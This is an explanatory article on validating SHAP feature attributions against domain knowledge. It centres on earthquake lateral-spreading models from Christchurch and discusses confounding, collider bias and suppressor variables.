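# Checking SHAP and other feature attributions against domain knowledge

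## What does a SHAP value measure, and what can it be checked against?

Feature attribution methods split a machine-learning model's prediction into parts and assign one part to each input. One of the most widely used is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). Engineers use SHAP to debug models. Scientists often train a model on data about a natural phenomenon and interpret the SHAP values as findings about the phenomenon itself. That interpretation is in doubt when an attribution contradicts established knowledge, for instance when strong earthquake shaking appears to protect the ground from failing. The cause may be the data, the model or the way SHAP computes its values, and occasionally the accepted knowledge is wrong.

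A model here is a function, fitted to past cases, that takes several numbers and returns one. Each input variable is a feature, such as the depth of groundwater at a site or a patient's age, and the quantity the model predicts is the target. An attribution is a number that assigns part of a prediction to one feature. SHAP is a post-hoc method, meaning it works on the trained model without changing it.

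A feature attribution has no meaning until someone has chosen what to compare the feature's value with. This is true even for a linear model, where the prediction is a constant plus a sum of terms $\beta_i x_i$. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) points out that treating $\beta_i x_i$ as the share of feature $i$ implicitly compares $x_i$ with zero, which is often an arbitrary choice. In the paper's example, a linear model uses height, weight and gender. A man's gender receives an attribution of 0 if men are coded as 0 and −10 if men are coded as 1, although the man and the prediction are the same in both cases.

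### From a game to a model

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payout among players. Chen and colleagues explain it with a company whose profit $v(S)$ depends on the set $S$ of employees who come to work that day. Employee $i$ receives

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

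Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ employees, and $S$ runs over every group without $i$, including the empty group. The square bracket is the marginal contribution of $i$, which is the group's profit with $i$ minus its profit without $i$. The fraction in front is a weight. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, read it as the probability that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$ when the employees arrive one at a time in random order. This happens in $|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!$ of the $d!$ possible orders. The Shapley value is therefore the average of what $i$ adds on arrival, over all orders.

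Shapley proved that his rule is the only one with all four of these properties: the shares add up to the whole payout; two players who always contribute the same amount get the same share; a player who never contributes anything gets nothing; and when two games are added together, so are the shares. This uniqueness is much of the method's appeal, but the theorem covers only how to divide the payout, not what the payout should be.

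A model needs a value for every feature, so applying Shapley's formula requires a value function, a rule that fixes what counts as the model's output when only some features are known. Lundberg and Lee chose the model's expected output given the known features. Since that expectation is hard to compute, they approximated it by treating the features as independent. In practice, the software keeps the known values, fills in the unknown features with values from a sample of other cases (the background data), runs the model on each of these mixed rows and averages the results. Other rules for filling in the unknown features can lead to different attributions.

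When no feature is known, the calculation returns the average prediction over the background data. This is the baseline. When all features are known, it returns the prediction itself. The SHAP values fill the distance between the two:

$$f(x)=v(\varnothing)+\phi_1+\dots+\phi_d$$

Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is $w_i(x_i-\bar{x}_i)$, the coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its average, so the contribution is measured from the average instead of from zero.

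### A calculation by hand

Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2024) give an invented example in *Explainable AI models for predicting liquefaction-induced lateral spreading*. Lateral spreading is the sideways movement of ground that an earthquake has turned to liquid. The model predicts a site's risk score, from 0 to 100, using three features: the distance to the nearest river (L, 150 metres at this site), the peak ground acceleration (PGA, the strongest shaking at the site, 0.35 g or 35% of the acceleration of gravity) and the groundwater depth (GWD, 1.5 metres). The site's score is 60 and the baseline is 50, which leaves 10 points to distribute among the features.

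The value function gives these scores for the partial sets: L alone 70, PGA alone 5, GWD alone 20, L with PGA 50, L with GWD 45, and PGA with GWD 40. The three features can be added in six orders. In the order L, PGA, GWD, the score starts at 50, rises to 70 with L, falls to 50 with PGA and ends at 60 with GWD, so the contributions are +20, −20 and +10. The contributions in the other five orders are calculated the same way.

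| Order of arrival | L | PGA | GWD |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, PGA, GWD | +20 | −20 | +10 |
| L, GWD, PGA | +20 | +15 | −25 |
| PGA, L, GWD | +45 | −45 | +10 |
| PGA, GWD, L | +20 | −45 | +35 |
| GWD, L, PGA | +25 | +15 | −30 |
| GWD, PGA, L | +20 | +20 | −30 |
| **Average (SHAP value)** | **+25** | **−10** | **−5** |

Every row sums to 10, because every order leads from 50 to 60, and so the averages sum to 10 as well. The formula reaches the same numbers with fewer terms, since some rows repeat a contribution. For L it is ⅓(70 − 50) + ⅙(50 − 5) + ⅙(45 − 20) + ⅓(60 − 40) = 25. (The formula as Hsiao and colleagues print it lets $S$ run over all subsets; those that already contain the player have to be left out.)

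PGA's average contribution is −10, but its contribution is not −10 in any of the six orders. It ranges from −45 to +20, depending on which features were added before it. A spread like this shows that the features interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the values of the others.

### Why one sign proves little

The SHAP value for peak ground acceleration (PGA) can be negative even if the model correctly treats stronger shaking as raising the risk of ground failure. Suppose a linear model adds 100 points of risk for every additional g of PGA. If the background sites averaged 0.45 g, a site with 0.35 g gets a SHAP value of 100 × (0.35 − 0.45) = −10. If the background sites averaged 0.30 g instead, the same site under the same model gets +5. The negative value here means only that the site shook less than the background average.

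Changing the baseline can also move credit from one feature to another. Sarpong and Commey use the model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each feature receives ½. With the baseline (1, 0), the first feature receives 0 and the second receives 1, because only the second differs from the baseline. Both answers are correct. Chen and colleagues see this as an advantage. With a background of older men, SHAP values explain why one older man's predicted mortality differs from that of older men in general, which may be what a doctor wants to know.

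The trend in a feature's SHAP value, meaning how the value changes as the feature changes, can conflict with physics. This trend reflects the model's behavior fairly closely. If a model's predicted risk never falls when PGA rises and everything else stays fixed, then $v(S\cup\{\text{PGA}\})$ in the Shapley formula cannot fall as the site's PGA rises. $v(S)$ does not depend on the site's PGA, because background values replace it, so PGA's SHAP value cannot fall either. This argument requires the independent filling described above, and it holds for one site with its other features fixed. Two real sites usually differ in several ways at once, so comparing a pair gives only weak evidence that the model has the direction wrong. A falling trend across many otherwise similar sites is good evidence of that, but a single negative SHAP value is not evidence of it.

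### Local and global readings

A SHAP value belongs to one prediction, so its first use is to explain that prediction. The usual display is the waterfall plot, which SHAP's software documentation describes as moving step by step from the expected output under the background data to the final prediction. A lecture from the course Interpretable Machine Learning at LMU Munich gives an example from a model of bicycle hire. The average prediction is 4,515 and the prediction for one observation is 2,573. Temperature accounts for −1,654 of the difference, wind speed for −322 and humidity for +34. Humidity's small value is an average of positive and negative contributions, since humidity adds 120 when it is the first feature added and subtracts 50 when it is the last.

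For yes-or-no targets, the units are often log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no", so zero means a 50% probability of "yes". The model that Hsiao and colleagues trained on data from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake has a baseline of −0.369, which corresponds to a probability of about 41%.

Global readings combine the SHAP values of many cases. In a beeswarm plot, each feature has a row and each case is a dot. The dot's horizontal position shows the SHAP value, and its colour shows the feature's value. If a feature's high values sit on the right and its low values on the left, the model's output tends to rise with that feature. A dependence plot (the software calls it a scatter plot) shows a single feature, with its value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical. SHAP's *scatter plot* page recommends looking at the vertical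 spread as well, because when dots with the same feature value lie far apart, another feature is altering the effect. The page's plots also have a grey histogram of the feature's values along the bottom. It is often overlooked, but it matters because a sharp bend in the curve may rest on a handful of cases.

Most people rank features by averaging the absolute SHAP values over all cases. According to SHAP's *beeswarm plot* page, this favours features with a broad, moderate effect over those with a rare, large one. In the documentation's income data, age ranks first by mean absolute value, while capital gains rank first by largest single value. Taking absolute values also discards the sign, so a bar chart of importance looks the same whether the model has learned that shaking destroys ground or protects it. Checking a model against physics therefore requires the beeswarm or the dependence plot.

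Three other methods recur in this literature. LIME fits a simple model, usually linear, to the original model's behaviour near one case and uses the simple model's coefficients as attributions. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among the cases and measures how much accuracy the model loses, which gives only a global ranking of features. Integrated gradients averages the model's slope with respect to a feature along a straight line from a baseline to the case, then multiplies that average by the feature's change in value between the two.

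### Four things that can disagree

A claim such as "shaking lowers the risk" may be about mechanisms in the world, the data, the model, or the explanation. The data are a limited and imperfect record of the world, the model is fitted to the data, and SHAP computes the explanation from the model. Much confusion about conflicting attributions comes from switching between these four meanings.

*Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues in SHAP's documentation, gives an example in which the data, the model, the explanation and the true effects can all be inspected. It simulates customers who may or may not renew a subscription, so every true effect is known. In the simulation, running into a software bug makes renewal slightly less likely, and reporting one has no effect. However, customers who report more bugs renew more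 often, because people who need the product use it more, meet more bugs and bother to report them. A model trained on these data learned the positive relationship, and SHAP displayed it. The explanation therefore matches the model and the data but not the true effects. Whether this is a defect depends on the purpose. The pattern is useful for forecasting revenue but misleading for deciding what to change, since it would suggest that more bugs lead to more renewals.

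An attribution can also disagree with domain knowledge because the model missed a relationship that is plainly in the data, or because the explanation misdescribes the model. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows that one way of handling absent features gives credit to body mass index in a mortality model that does not include it.

Faithfulness is agreement between an explanation and the model. A relationship is physically plausible if it agrees with established mechanisms, whatever the model computes. The bug-report attribution is faithful but physically implausible. An explanation can also be unfaithful but plausible, listing just the factors an expert would expect while the model relies on something else. In work on explainable AI, "plausibility" often has another meaning. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia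 Prognosis* (2026) cites Jacovi and Goldberg, who called an explanation plausible if it convinces its reader and held that only faithfulness can be evaluated without human judgement. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that a fluent and persuasive explanation can still fail to capture the computation behind an output. A convincing explanation may also be physically wrong, and *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) lists "domain validity", agreement with accepted professional knowledge, as a criterion separate from fidelity and from making sense to the user. Physical plausibility is closest to domain validity.

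### What "statistically strong" can mean

People often defend a surprising attribution by calling it statistically strong. They may mean that the model is accurate on cases it was not trained on, that the feature ranks high, or that its SHAP value has little sampling error. These properties are useful, but they are not evidence about mechanism.

Sampling error is the easiest to deal with. An exact calculation needs the value function for all $2^d$ sets of features, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. Software for arbitrary models therefore samples orders in which features are added. The variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the number of orders sampled, so sampling four times as many halves the typical error. A narrow error bar for sampling error means that repeating the calculation with the same model and background data would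 give about the same result. A high rank means that the feature changes the model's output a lot.

Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that accurate predictions don't establish that a model has learned the right relationship, because a validation test only compares predictions with outcomes. Suppose that sick and healthy patients are positioned differently for chest X-rays in every hospital available for testing. One model reads the positioning instead of the lungs, and another reads the disease itself. Both make identical predictions on all of these patients, so no test on them can distinguish the models, and adding hospitals where the same link holds doesn't help. A sick patient positioned like a healthy one would reveal the difference, but by assumption no such patient is available. Someone has to create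 the case, for example by altering an image, or know from other evidence where the link breaks.

Oh and Jin go further and imagine a model that agrees with the phenomenon on every possible input. They argue that even this model might reach its outputs by a process quite unlike nature's. Their extreme case seems less troubling than the X-ray case when the question is only the direction of an effect, because a model that was right for every combination of inputs, including combinations that never occur together, would also respond in the right direction when one input changed. But real models have been compared with the world only on the combinations that someone happened to record.

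They conclude that a faithful attribution from an accurate model can be useful to science by suggesting how a phenomenon might work. To count as even a serious candidate, that suggestion needs support from outside the data, model and explanation, such as independent theory, evidence from systems that are already understood, or an experiment.

### The forms that domain knowledge takes

Domain knowledge is one such outside source, and it can be vague or exact. Often it is only the expected sign of a feature's effect. For example, shallow groundwater makes lateral spreading more likely, so the SHAP values for groundwater depth should go from positive at shallow sites to negative at deep ones.

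Monotonicity is a stricter check than sign. At a given site, with the soil and the water table unchanged, more shaking should never lower the predicted risk. A model whose predicted risk rises overall with peak ground acceleration (PGA) but dips partway has the expected sign but violates monotonicity.

Other domain knowledge concerns the value at which a relationship changes. For example, engineers push an instrumented cone into the ground and use its readings to calculate an index of soil type. High values mean fine-grained, clayey soil, which builds up less water pressure during shaking and is hard to liquefy. Hsiao and colleagues saw more sites without lateral spreading where the median index exceeded 2.5. Given such a threshold, we expect the model's output to drop near that value, and a sharp change elsewhere needs an explanation.

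Sometimes a feature should have no effect on the prediction. Oh and Jin describe a study by DeGrave and colleagues (2021) of networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The image regions driving the predictions included laterality markers, the labels that identify the left or right side of the body. When the researchers swapped the markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays, the networks' output changed much more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. The marker has nothing to do with the lungs, so any sizeable attribution to it conflicts with domain knowledge. The networks lost about half their performance on X-rays from new hospitals.

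Interactions are harder to check, because the trend for one feature can look wrong even when the joint relationship is right. Loose soil is more prone to liquefy, yet in the Christchurch data Hsiao and colleagues found a cluster of loose-soil sites that had not spread. Most of these sites had fine-grained soil. Looseness matters where the soil is sandy, so someone who tested the model against the rule "loose soil is dangerous" alone would have wrongly concluded that it had made an error.

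Finally, an effect can have the right sign but an implausible size. A ten-centimetre difference in groundwater depth might reasonably change a risk estimate slightly. If it changed the SHAP value by 2.8 in log-odds, enough to raise a site's predicted chance of failure from 20% to 80%, an engineer would suspect the model even though the sign was correct.

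## How did a physically wrong explanation come to rank first in an earthquake model?

In 2024 Hsiao and colleagues found that the SHAP explanations of their Christchurch earthquake model conflicted with soil mechanics, and they traced much of the conflict to the training data. Most of the model's predictions were correct, and it relied on peak ground acceleration (PGA) more than on any other feature. Yet at many strongly shaken sites, high PGA lowered the predicted risk of lateral spreading.

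### What stronger shaking does to the ground

Liquefaction happens in loose, sandy, waterlogged soil. Shaking raises the pressure of the water between the grains, and the soil loses strength until it behaves like a dense liquid. Lateral spreading can follow where the ground slopes gently or lies near a free face, such as a riverbank. *Investigating the Effect of CPT in Lateral Spreading Prediction Using Explainable AI* (Hsiao, Rathje and Kumar, 2025) lists cracked ground, uneven settlement and displaced foundations and pipes among the results. In the Canterbury earthquakes of 2010 and 2011, liquefaction affected 51,000 of 140,000 residential properties and damaged about 15,000 beyond economic repair, according to *Liquefaction Ejecta Case Histories for 2010-11 Canterbury Earthquakes* (Mijic, Bray and van Ballegooy, 2022).

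Strong shaking makes the ground spread only if the soil is loose enough to liquefy, the water table is shallow, and the ground has room to move, such as toward a river. A strongly shaken site can therefore be safer than a weakly shaken one if its soil is denser or the river is further away. The monotonicity check compares each site only with itself, under weaker and stronger shaking, so these other conditions stay the same.

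*Lateral spreading in the Canterbury earthquakes* (Bowen, Jacka and colleagues, 2012) describes a similar comparison in the suburb of Avondale. Site B liquefied but did not spread in September 2010, at a PGA of 0.19 g. It did spread in February 2011, at 0.37 g. The February earthquake had a smaller magnitude (6.2 against 7.1), which usually means shorter shaking and should have made spreading less likely. Nearby Site A has a similar soil profile and is about as far from the river, but its sand is looser, and it spread both times.

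The dataset behind the 2024 model covers only the February earthquake, so every site has a single PGA value. A model can therefore learn about shaking only by comparing sites, which also differ in soil, elevation and distance to the river.

### A wrong trend in an accurate model

The dataset has 6,505 sites. Its displacements come from *Liquefaction-Induced Horizontal Displacements from the Canterbury Earthquake Sequence in New Zealand* (Rathje, Secara and colleagues, 2017), which measured ground movement by matching pairs of satellite images. A site counts as lateral spreading if it moved more than 0.3 metres, because the method cannot reliably distinguish smaller movements from none. By that rule, 2,752 sites (42%) spread. The five features are PGA, groundwater depth, distance to the river, ground slope and elevation.

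Model A, as Hsiao and colleagues call it, uses XGBoost, a method that builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Each tree sorts sites using yes-or-no tests, such as whether PGA is below 0.52 g, and assigns them a number that goes into their score. This procedure doesn't require the score to rise with PGA. If sites in a narrow band of PGA rarely spread, the trees can give that band its own low score. Model A classified 84.21% of 975 test sites correctly, whereas predicting no spreading at every site would have been right for 57%.

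The first sign of a problem was at Site 56297, which the model got wrong. A PGA of only 0.367 g added 0.4 to the score there, while higher PGAs of 0.444 g and 0.473 g added only 0.06 and 0.13 at two other sites. A few sites weren't enough to establish a pattern, so Hsiao and colleagues made a beeswarm plot of all of them. Distance to the river behaved as expected, with SHAP values above +2 within 175 metres of the river and below −2 beyond 1.71 kilometres. Groundwater depth also had the right trend. But PGA had the wrong one, as its positive SHAP values gathered around 0.37 g and a distinct cluster of negative values lay above 0.52 g.

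At one site, a PGA of 0.376 g contributed +1.29, which multiplies the odds of spreading by about 3.6. At another, a higher PGA of 0.532 g contributed −2.05, which divides the odds by almost 8. The second site's baseline and other features add up to about +0.83, a probability of 70%, and PGA lowers it to 23%. Model A classified both sites correctly, so comparing predictions with outcomes would not have revealed the problem at either.

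PGA also ranked first among the five features, with a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.84. Elevation came third with 0.66 and slope last with 0.19. The sites above 0.52 g cannot have produced this ranking. They make up less than 3% of the training data, so even if PGA contributed −2.05 at every one of them, they would account for only about 0.06 of the 0.84. PGA ranks first because the model uses it heavily across the whole city, whether or not that use makes physical sense.

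### Back to the training data

The negative values match the training data, in which 83% of the sites above 0.52 g did not spread, compared with 58% of all sites. A model that fits these data well has to give most of those sites a low score.

The positive values at low PGA are harder to explain. Hsiao and colleagues point out that, of the training sites with a PGA between 0.37 and 0.375 g, 46% spread. But the overall rate is 42%, a difference of less than 0.2 in log-odds, so a contribution of +1.29 must come mostly from how PGA combines with other features.

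Elevation is one of these. Hsiao and colleagues split the training sites in two bands of peak ground acceleration (PGA) by elevation, then counted how many in each group had spread laterally.

| PGA | Higher sites that spread | Lower sites that spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0.43–0.47 g (divided at 3 m) | 77% | 44% |
| 0.47–0.50 g (divided at 4 m) | 16% | 58% |

On the lower ground, spreading was more common in the band with stronger shaking, as we would expect from physics. This comparison is rough because the dividing heights differ. The pattern reverses on the higher ground, where the share with spreading falls from 77% to 16%. Hsiao and colleagues explain these two figures differently.

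The 77% rests on doubtful labels. According to the satellite images, this cluster of sites moved sideways, but field records in the New Zealand Geotechnical Database describe the area as having "minor liquefaction with no apparent lateral movement". The field records are based on cracks, whereas the images register horizontal displacement whether or not the ground cracked. Bowen and colleagues found a similar disagreement when they measured displacement with laser surveys. Properties with moderate, minor or no liquefaction appeared to have moved 10 to 30 centimetres, more than their few cracks suggested, and the researchers attributed much of this to noise. Their method differs from the one behind Model A's labels, but errors of that size would matter for any label that depends on a 30-centimetre threshold. If the field records are right, some of the lateral spreading that Model A learned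 to predict between 0.43 and 0.47 g did not happen, and stronger shaking looks safer by comparison.

The 16% has a physical explanation. These sites are much higher and further from the river, so they were unlikely to spread however hard they shook. Bowen and colleagues similarly found that the ground on the upper river terraces liquefied widely but did not spread much, and they infer that the denser soil there lost less of its strength. Hsiao and colleagues apply the explanation to high PGA in general, but the sites they mapped lie between 0.47 and 0.50 g. They give only the count for the group above 0.52 g, so the cause there is less certain.

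Model A could have lowered the scores of these sites through elevation and distance to the river alone, since both are features. But training only improves the fit to the labels, and where high ground, distance from the river and strong shaking occur together, a split on PGA may separate the sites as well as a split on elevation. PGA also varies gradually across a city, so a narrow range of PGA values tends to correspond to particular districts and to any peculiarities in their soil or labels.

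Rathje and Durante, who made the dataset, had left PGA out of an earlier model of 1,702 Christchurch sites because it varied so little there that it might give "misleading results" (*On the Use of Machine Learning Techniques to Predict Lateral Spreading Displacement*, 2020). That model reached 88% accuracy using only river distance, slope and groundwater depth. They included PGA when they moved to more than 7,300 sites in *An exploration of the use of machine learning to predict lateral spreading* (Durante and Rathje, 2021), and it was among the features that contributed most to accuracy. They cautioned that all their data came from one earthquake in one geologic setting.

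River distances caused a different kind of error. In one district, Model A missed three quarters of the test sites that had spread, and the missed sites line up with the Shirley stream. The distance feature ignored this stream and measured each site's distance from the larger Avon River, so ground beside the stream appeared far from any free face. Site 56297, for example, moved 0.388 metres, but Model A gave it a 16% probability of spreading, largely because its recorded distance of 2,104 metres contributed −1.6. This is also the site where a low PGA contributed +0.4. Low PGA may have compensated for the missing stream in the model, but Hsiao and colleagues did not test this. Adding every stream might not help, since spreading was rare along other small creeks.

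### Soil tests left PGA in first place

Model A had no soil properties, so Hsiao and colleagues trained Model B with four more features from cone penetration tests: the median and standard deviation of soil type and of soil strength over the four metres below the water table. PGA still ranked first, with a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.68, and its trend was still counterintuitive. Test accuracy was 82.77%. Model C dropped slope and the two strength features and reached 85.54%, again with PGA first. Out of 975 test cases, Model B got 14 fewer right than Model A and Model C got 13 more, so both changes could easily be chance.

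The soil features did matter at individual sites. One site, a kilometre from the river, had not spread, but Model A gave it a 61% probability of spreading. Tests there showed dense sand, which resists liquefaction, and Model B correctly predicted no spreading. Another site, 99 metres from the river, had spread, as Model A predicted. Tests there indicated clayey soil, which lowered Model B's score so much that it wrongly predicted no spreading. The soil contributions made engineering sense in both cases.

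A median over four metres is a crude summary of a soil profile, and better summaries improved accuracy a little. In a 2025 study, Hsiao and colleagues used a neural network to compress each profile of 200 readings into ten numbers. On a smaller set of 3,364 sites, accuracy was 0.79 without soil data, 0.82 with the medians and standard deviations, and 0.83 with the compressed profiles. Elevation, PGA, groundwater depth and river distance were still the four most important features. Either the soil tests don't measure what kept the strongly shaken ground in place, or PGA is correlated with something else, such as which districts have doubtful labels.

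### The same flaw in a transparent model

Most of the evidence so far about the model's behaviour has come from SHAP, which might itself have introduced the odd pattern. In *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026) used an explainable boosting machine (EBM), which anyone can inspect without an attribution method. An EBM has one curve for each feature and a table for each chosen pair of features. To predict, it looks up the site's values in these curves and tables and adds the results, which are in log-odds. They trained it on a version of the Christchurch dataset with 7,291 sites, where it reached 80% accuracy, compared with 84% for XGBoost.

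The EBM's curve for PGA is mostly negative below 0.42 g, turns positive between 0.42 and 0.51 g with a peak near 0.46 g, and drops to strongly negative values above 0.51 g. The peak is in the same range as the doubtful labels in the 2024 study, and the drop is close to 0.52 g, where the cluster of negative SHAP values began. The table that combines elevation with PGA influences the predictions more than any other part of the model, which is consistent with the interaction found in 2024. The PGA pattern appears in this study even though the distance feature includes the Avon's tributaries, so the missing stream was probably not its main cause.

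The EBM's curve for groundwater depth is physically wrong at its shallow end, although groundwater depth had looked sensible in Model A. At depths of less than 0.7 metres the score is negative, so very shallow groundwater lowers the predicted chance of spreading. It should raise that chance, because a higher water table saturates more of the soil. Only 21 training sites had groundwater this shallow, and 2 of them had spread, compared with about 9 expected at the overall rate. The table for groundwater depth and PGA has a similar flaw. It subtracts 0.7 from the score where groundwater is shallower than 1.2 metres and PGA exceeds 0.51 g. Only 2 of the 35 training sites in that region had spread.

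Hsiao and colleagues suspect that something outside the model, such as soil type, kept these sites in place. This has some statistical support. If the 21 sites were independent draws from a population in which 42% spread, two or fewer would spread in roughly one sample out of 700, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, neighbouring sites share the same soil and are far from independent. The 21 sites may amount to only a few separate observations, which would also be a reason not to infer a general physical rule from them.

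One site in the study did not spread, although it is 90 metres from the river and shook at 0.52 g. The EBM classified it correctly, mainly because the table for river distance and PGA contributed −3.7, which divides the odds of spreading by 40. The model was therefore right about this site because it treated strong shaking near a river as a sign of safety.

SHAP plots for a random forest and an XGBoost model trained in the same study show the familiar reversal for PGA. In *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, Kumar (2026) also proved that his own XGBoost model, trained on the Christchurch data, can respond to PGA in the wrong direction, lowering the predicted risk for at least one site when PGA rises from 0.42 to 0.52 g and nothing else changes. SHAP therefore very likely described Model A correctly. The association between high PGA and stable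 ground was also real, at least in the labels, but it would be a mistake to conclude from it that shaking stabilises the ground.

### Sparse data or missing information?

Later papers describe the 2024 model somewhat differently. Kumar attributes its negative SHAP values for PGA to sparse training data in the "low-PGA, high-distance region". In the 2024 analysis, which was based on the plots and site counts, the negative values occur at high PGA. At Site 56297, which had low PGA and was far from the Avon, PGA's contribution was positive, and Hsiao and colleagues attributed the wrong prediction to the missing stream. Sparse data may well have contributed to the negative values above 0.52 g, where there are few sites, but it is a weaker explanation for the clusters between 0.43 and 0.50 g, which are in the middle of the dataset's range.

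The remedy depends on the cause. If the only problem were too few sites, more sites from the same earthquake would fix it. But if the strongly shaken ground stayed in place because its soil was dense, or if the labels in one district are wrong, more data of the same kind would repeat the pattern and make it look better established. Records of the same ground under different levels of shaking would be more useful, and Canterbury has them. Bowen and colleagues list four earthquakes that shook Christchurch's eastern suburbs between September 2010 and December 2011, with typical PGAs of 0.16 to 0.67 g. Each caused some lateral spreading.

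## Why do accurate models learn relationships that contradict the mechanism?

Training fits a model to recorded cases, and a relationship can improve the fit without describing a mechanism. In Christchurch, for example, many strongly shaken sites were also on high ground and far from the river. A model can learn the wrong direction for a feature's effect from data like these, and a faithful attribution will then show it.

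Causal diagrams help show how this happens. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from A to B means that changing A would change B. A feature can help predict the target even if no arrow leads from it to the target.

### Confounders and proxies

A confounder affects both the feature and the target. In the subscription simulation by Dillon and colleagues, the confounder is how much a customer needs the product, which nobody measures. Salespeople offer larger discounts to customers who seem uninterested, and those customers often leave anyway. A discount itself makes renewal slightly more likely, but the trained model learned that discounts go with fewer renewals, because the association created by need outweighed this small effect.

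A proxy predicts the target because it carries information about another variable. In the simulation, ad spending has no effect on renewal, but the company spends more on customers who use the product heavily or had a recent upgrade, and both of these make renewal more likely. The model had usage and upgrade as features and could have relied on them alone. But XGBoost penalises complexity during training, so it tends to use one feature that summarises two, and ad spending ended up among the three most important features.

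Usage and upgrade data are recorded, so an analyst can correct for them. Dillon and colleagues predicted both ad spending and renewal from the possible confounders, then tested whether the leftover variation in the two was related. They found no evidence that ad spending affects renewal (p = 0.85). An analyst can't make the same correction for discounts, because that would require measuring the customer's need.

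In medicine, a proxy can be a consequence of the target. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a paper on detecting shortcuts in medical imaging, cites models that recognised a collapsed lung by the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat it. The paper also cites a dataset in which the scanner's identity perfectly predicted hip-fracture labels.

### Sparse data and equally accurate models

A model can learn the wrong direction for a feature's effect even when the diagram correctly shows a single arrow from feature to target. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) studied predictions of ten-year survival for 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer. With everything else fixed, a more advanced stage should never raise the predicted chance of survival. A neural network and an XGBoost model both violated this constraint, and their curves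 had different shapes even though they were trained on the same data.

Sparse data may be part of the reason. The average stage was 2.0 with a standard deviation of only 0.3, which implies that at least roughly nine in ten patients were at stage 2, so the other parts of each curve are based on few cases. Vallon and colleagues also mention noise and selection bias, and concede that the exact cause is hard to identify. They focus mainly on underspecification, where one training procedure can produce many models that are equally accurate on held-out cases but behave differently in other respects. When they forced a model to follow the directions that clinicians expected, it performed no worse, so the wrong directions were not needed to fit the data.

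*Physics-Informed Gaussian Process Regression for the Constitutive Modeling of Concrete* (2026) reports a similar result for a model of concrete in which one quantity should always rise with pressure. Without a built-in constraint, the model reliably showed this trend only near its training data. Adding simulated data enlarged the reliable regions only slightly.

### Biased sampling

A collider is a variable caused by two others. Fixing its value, for example by choosing which cases enter a dataset, can create an association between the two causes.

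Weiskopf, Dorr and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Healthcare utilization is a collider* with an invented study of gout and rheumatoid arthritis, which they assume to be unrelated. Among 10,000 randomly chosen patients, the risk ratio is 1.0, so people with gout have arthritis as often as people without it. Among the 1,427 who attend the rheumatology clinic, the ratio is 0.11, and gout looks strongly protective. Either disease can bring a patient to the clinic, so a clinic patient without gout must have come for some other reason, which is often arthritis.

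A model trained on the clinic's records would learn that gout lowers the risk of arthritis, and it would predict well for new patients at the same clinic. The feature list would not reveal the problem, because attendance is a condition for being in the data rather than a feature. Weiskopf and colleagues warn that no later adjustment can repair a study that selects subjects this way. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* raises the same concern about many studies of COVID-19 risk factors. Inventories of past landslides can also have selection problems.

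The way training data are sampled can change what a model learns. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* describes an experiment with chest X-rays. In the original data, patients with fluid around the lungs were on average 51.3 years old and those without it 48.2. Researchers widened this gap to 11.2 years by preferentially dropping older patients without the fluid and younger patients with it. Models trained on the remaining images encoded age more strongly, although the disease was the same.

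### Suppressor variables

In the clinic example, the collider decided who was in the data. A collider can also be one of the model's features, and then one of its causes may become a suppressor variable, which improves predictions although it is unrelated to the target. The target and the suppressor each have an arrow to the same informative feature. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a minimal example:

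$$X_1 = Y - X_2$$

Here $Y$ is the target, and $X_2$ is independent of it. On its own $X_2$ is useless for prediction, while $X_1$ is informative but contaminated by $X_2$. A linear model $w_1X_1+w_2X_2$ has the output $w_1Y+(w_2-w_1)X_2$, as substituting for $X_1$ shows. Because $Y$ and $X_2$ are independent, the variance of the model's error is

$$(w_1-1)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)+(w_2-w_1)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_2)$$

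This is zero only when $w_1=w_2=1$. The best model therefore gives both features the same weight and predicts perfectly. If $Y$ and $X_2$ have equal variance, the best linear model without $X_2$ would leave half of the target's variance unexplained.

If someone changed $X_2$ in the real world, $X_1$ would change by the same amount in the opposite direction, and the model's output would stay the same. But SHAP with independent filling gives $X_2$ the value $x_2-\bar{x}_2$, which is generally not zero. Haufe and colleagues say that such examples call into question what it means for a model to "use" a feature.

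The sign of the suppressor's weight depends on how the suppressor enters the informative feature. In an example from *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), the informative feature is the signal plus a disturbance, and the suppressor is the disturbance alone. The exact solution subtracts the suppressor from the informative feature, with weights of 1 for the informative feature and −1 for the suppressor, so the suppressor appears to lower the target.

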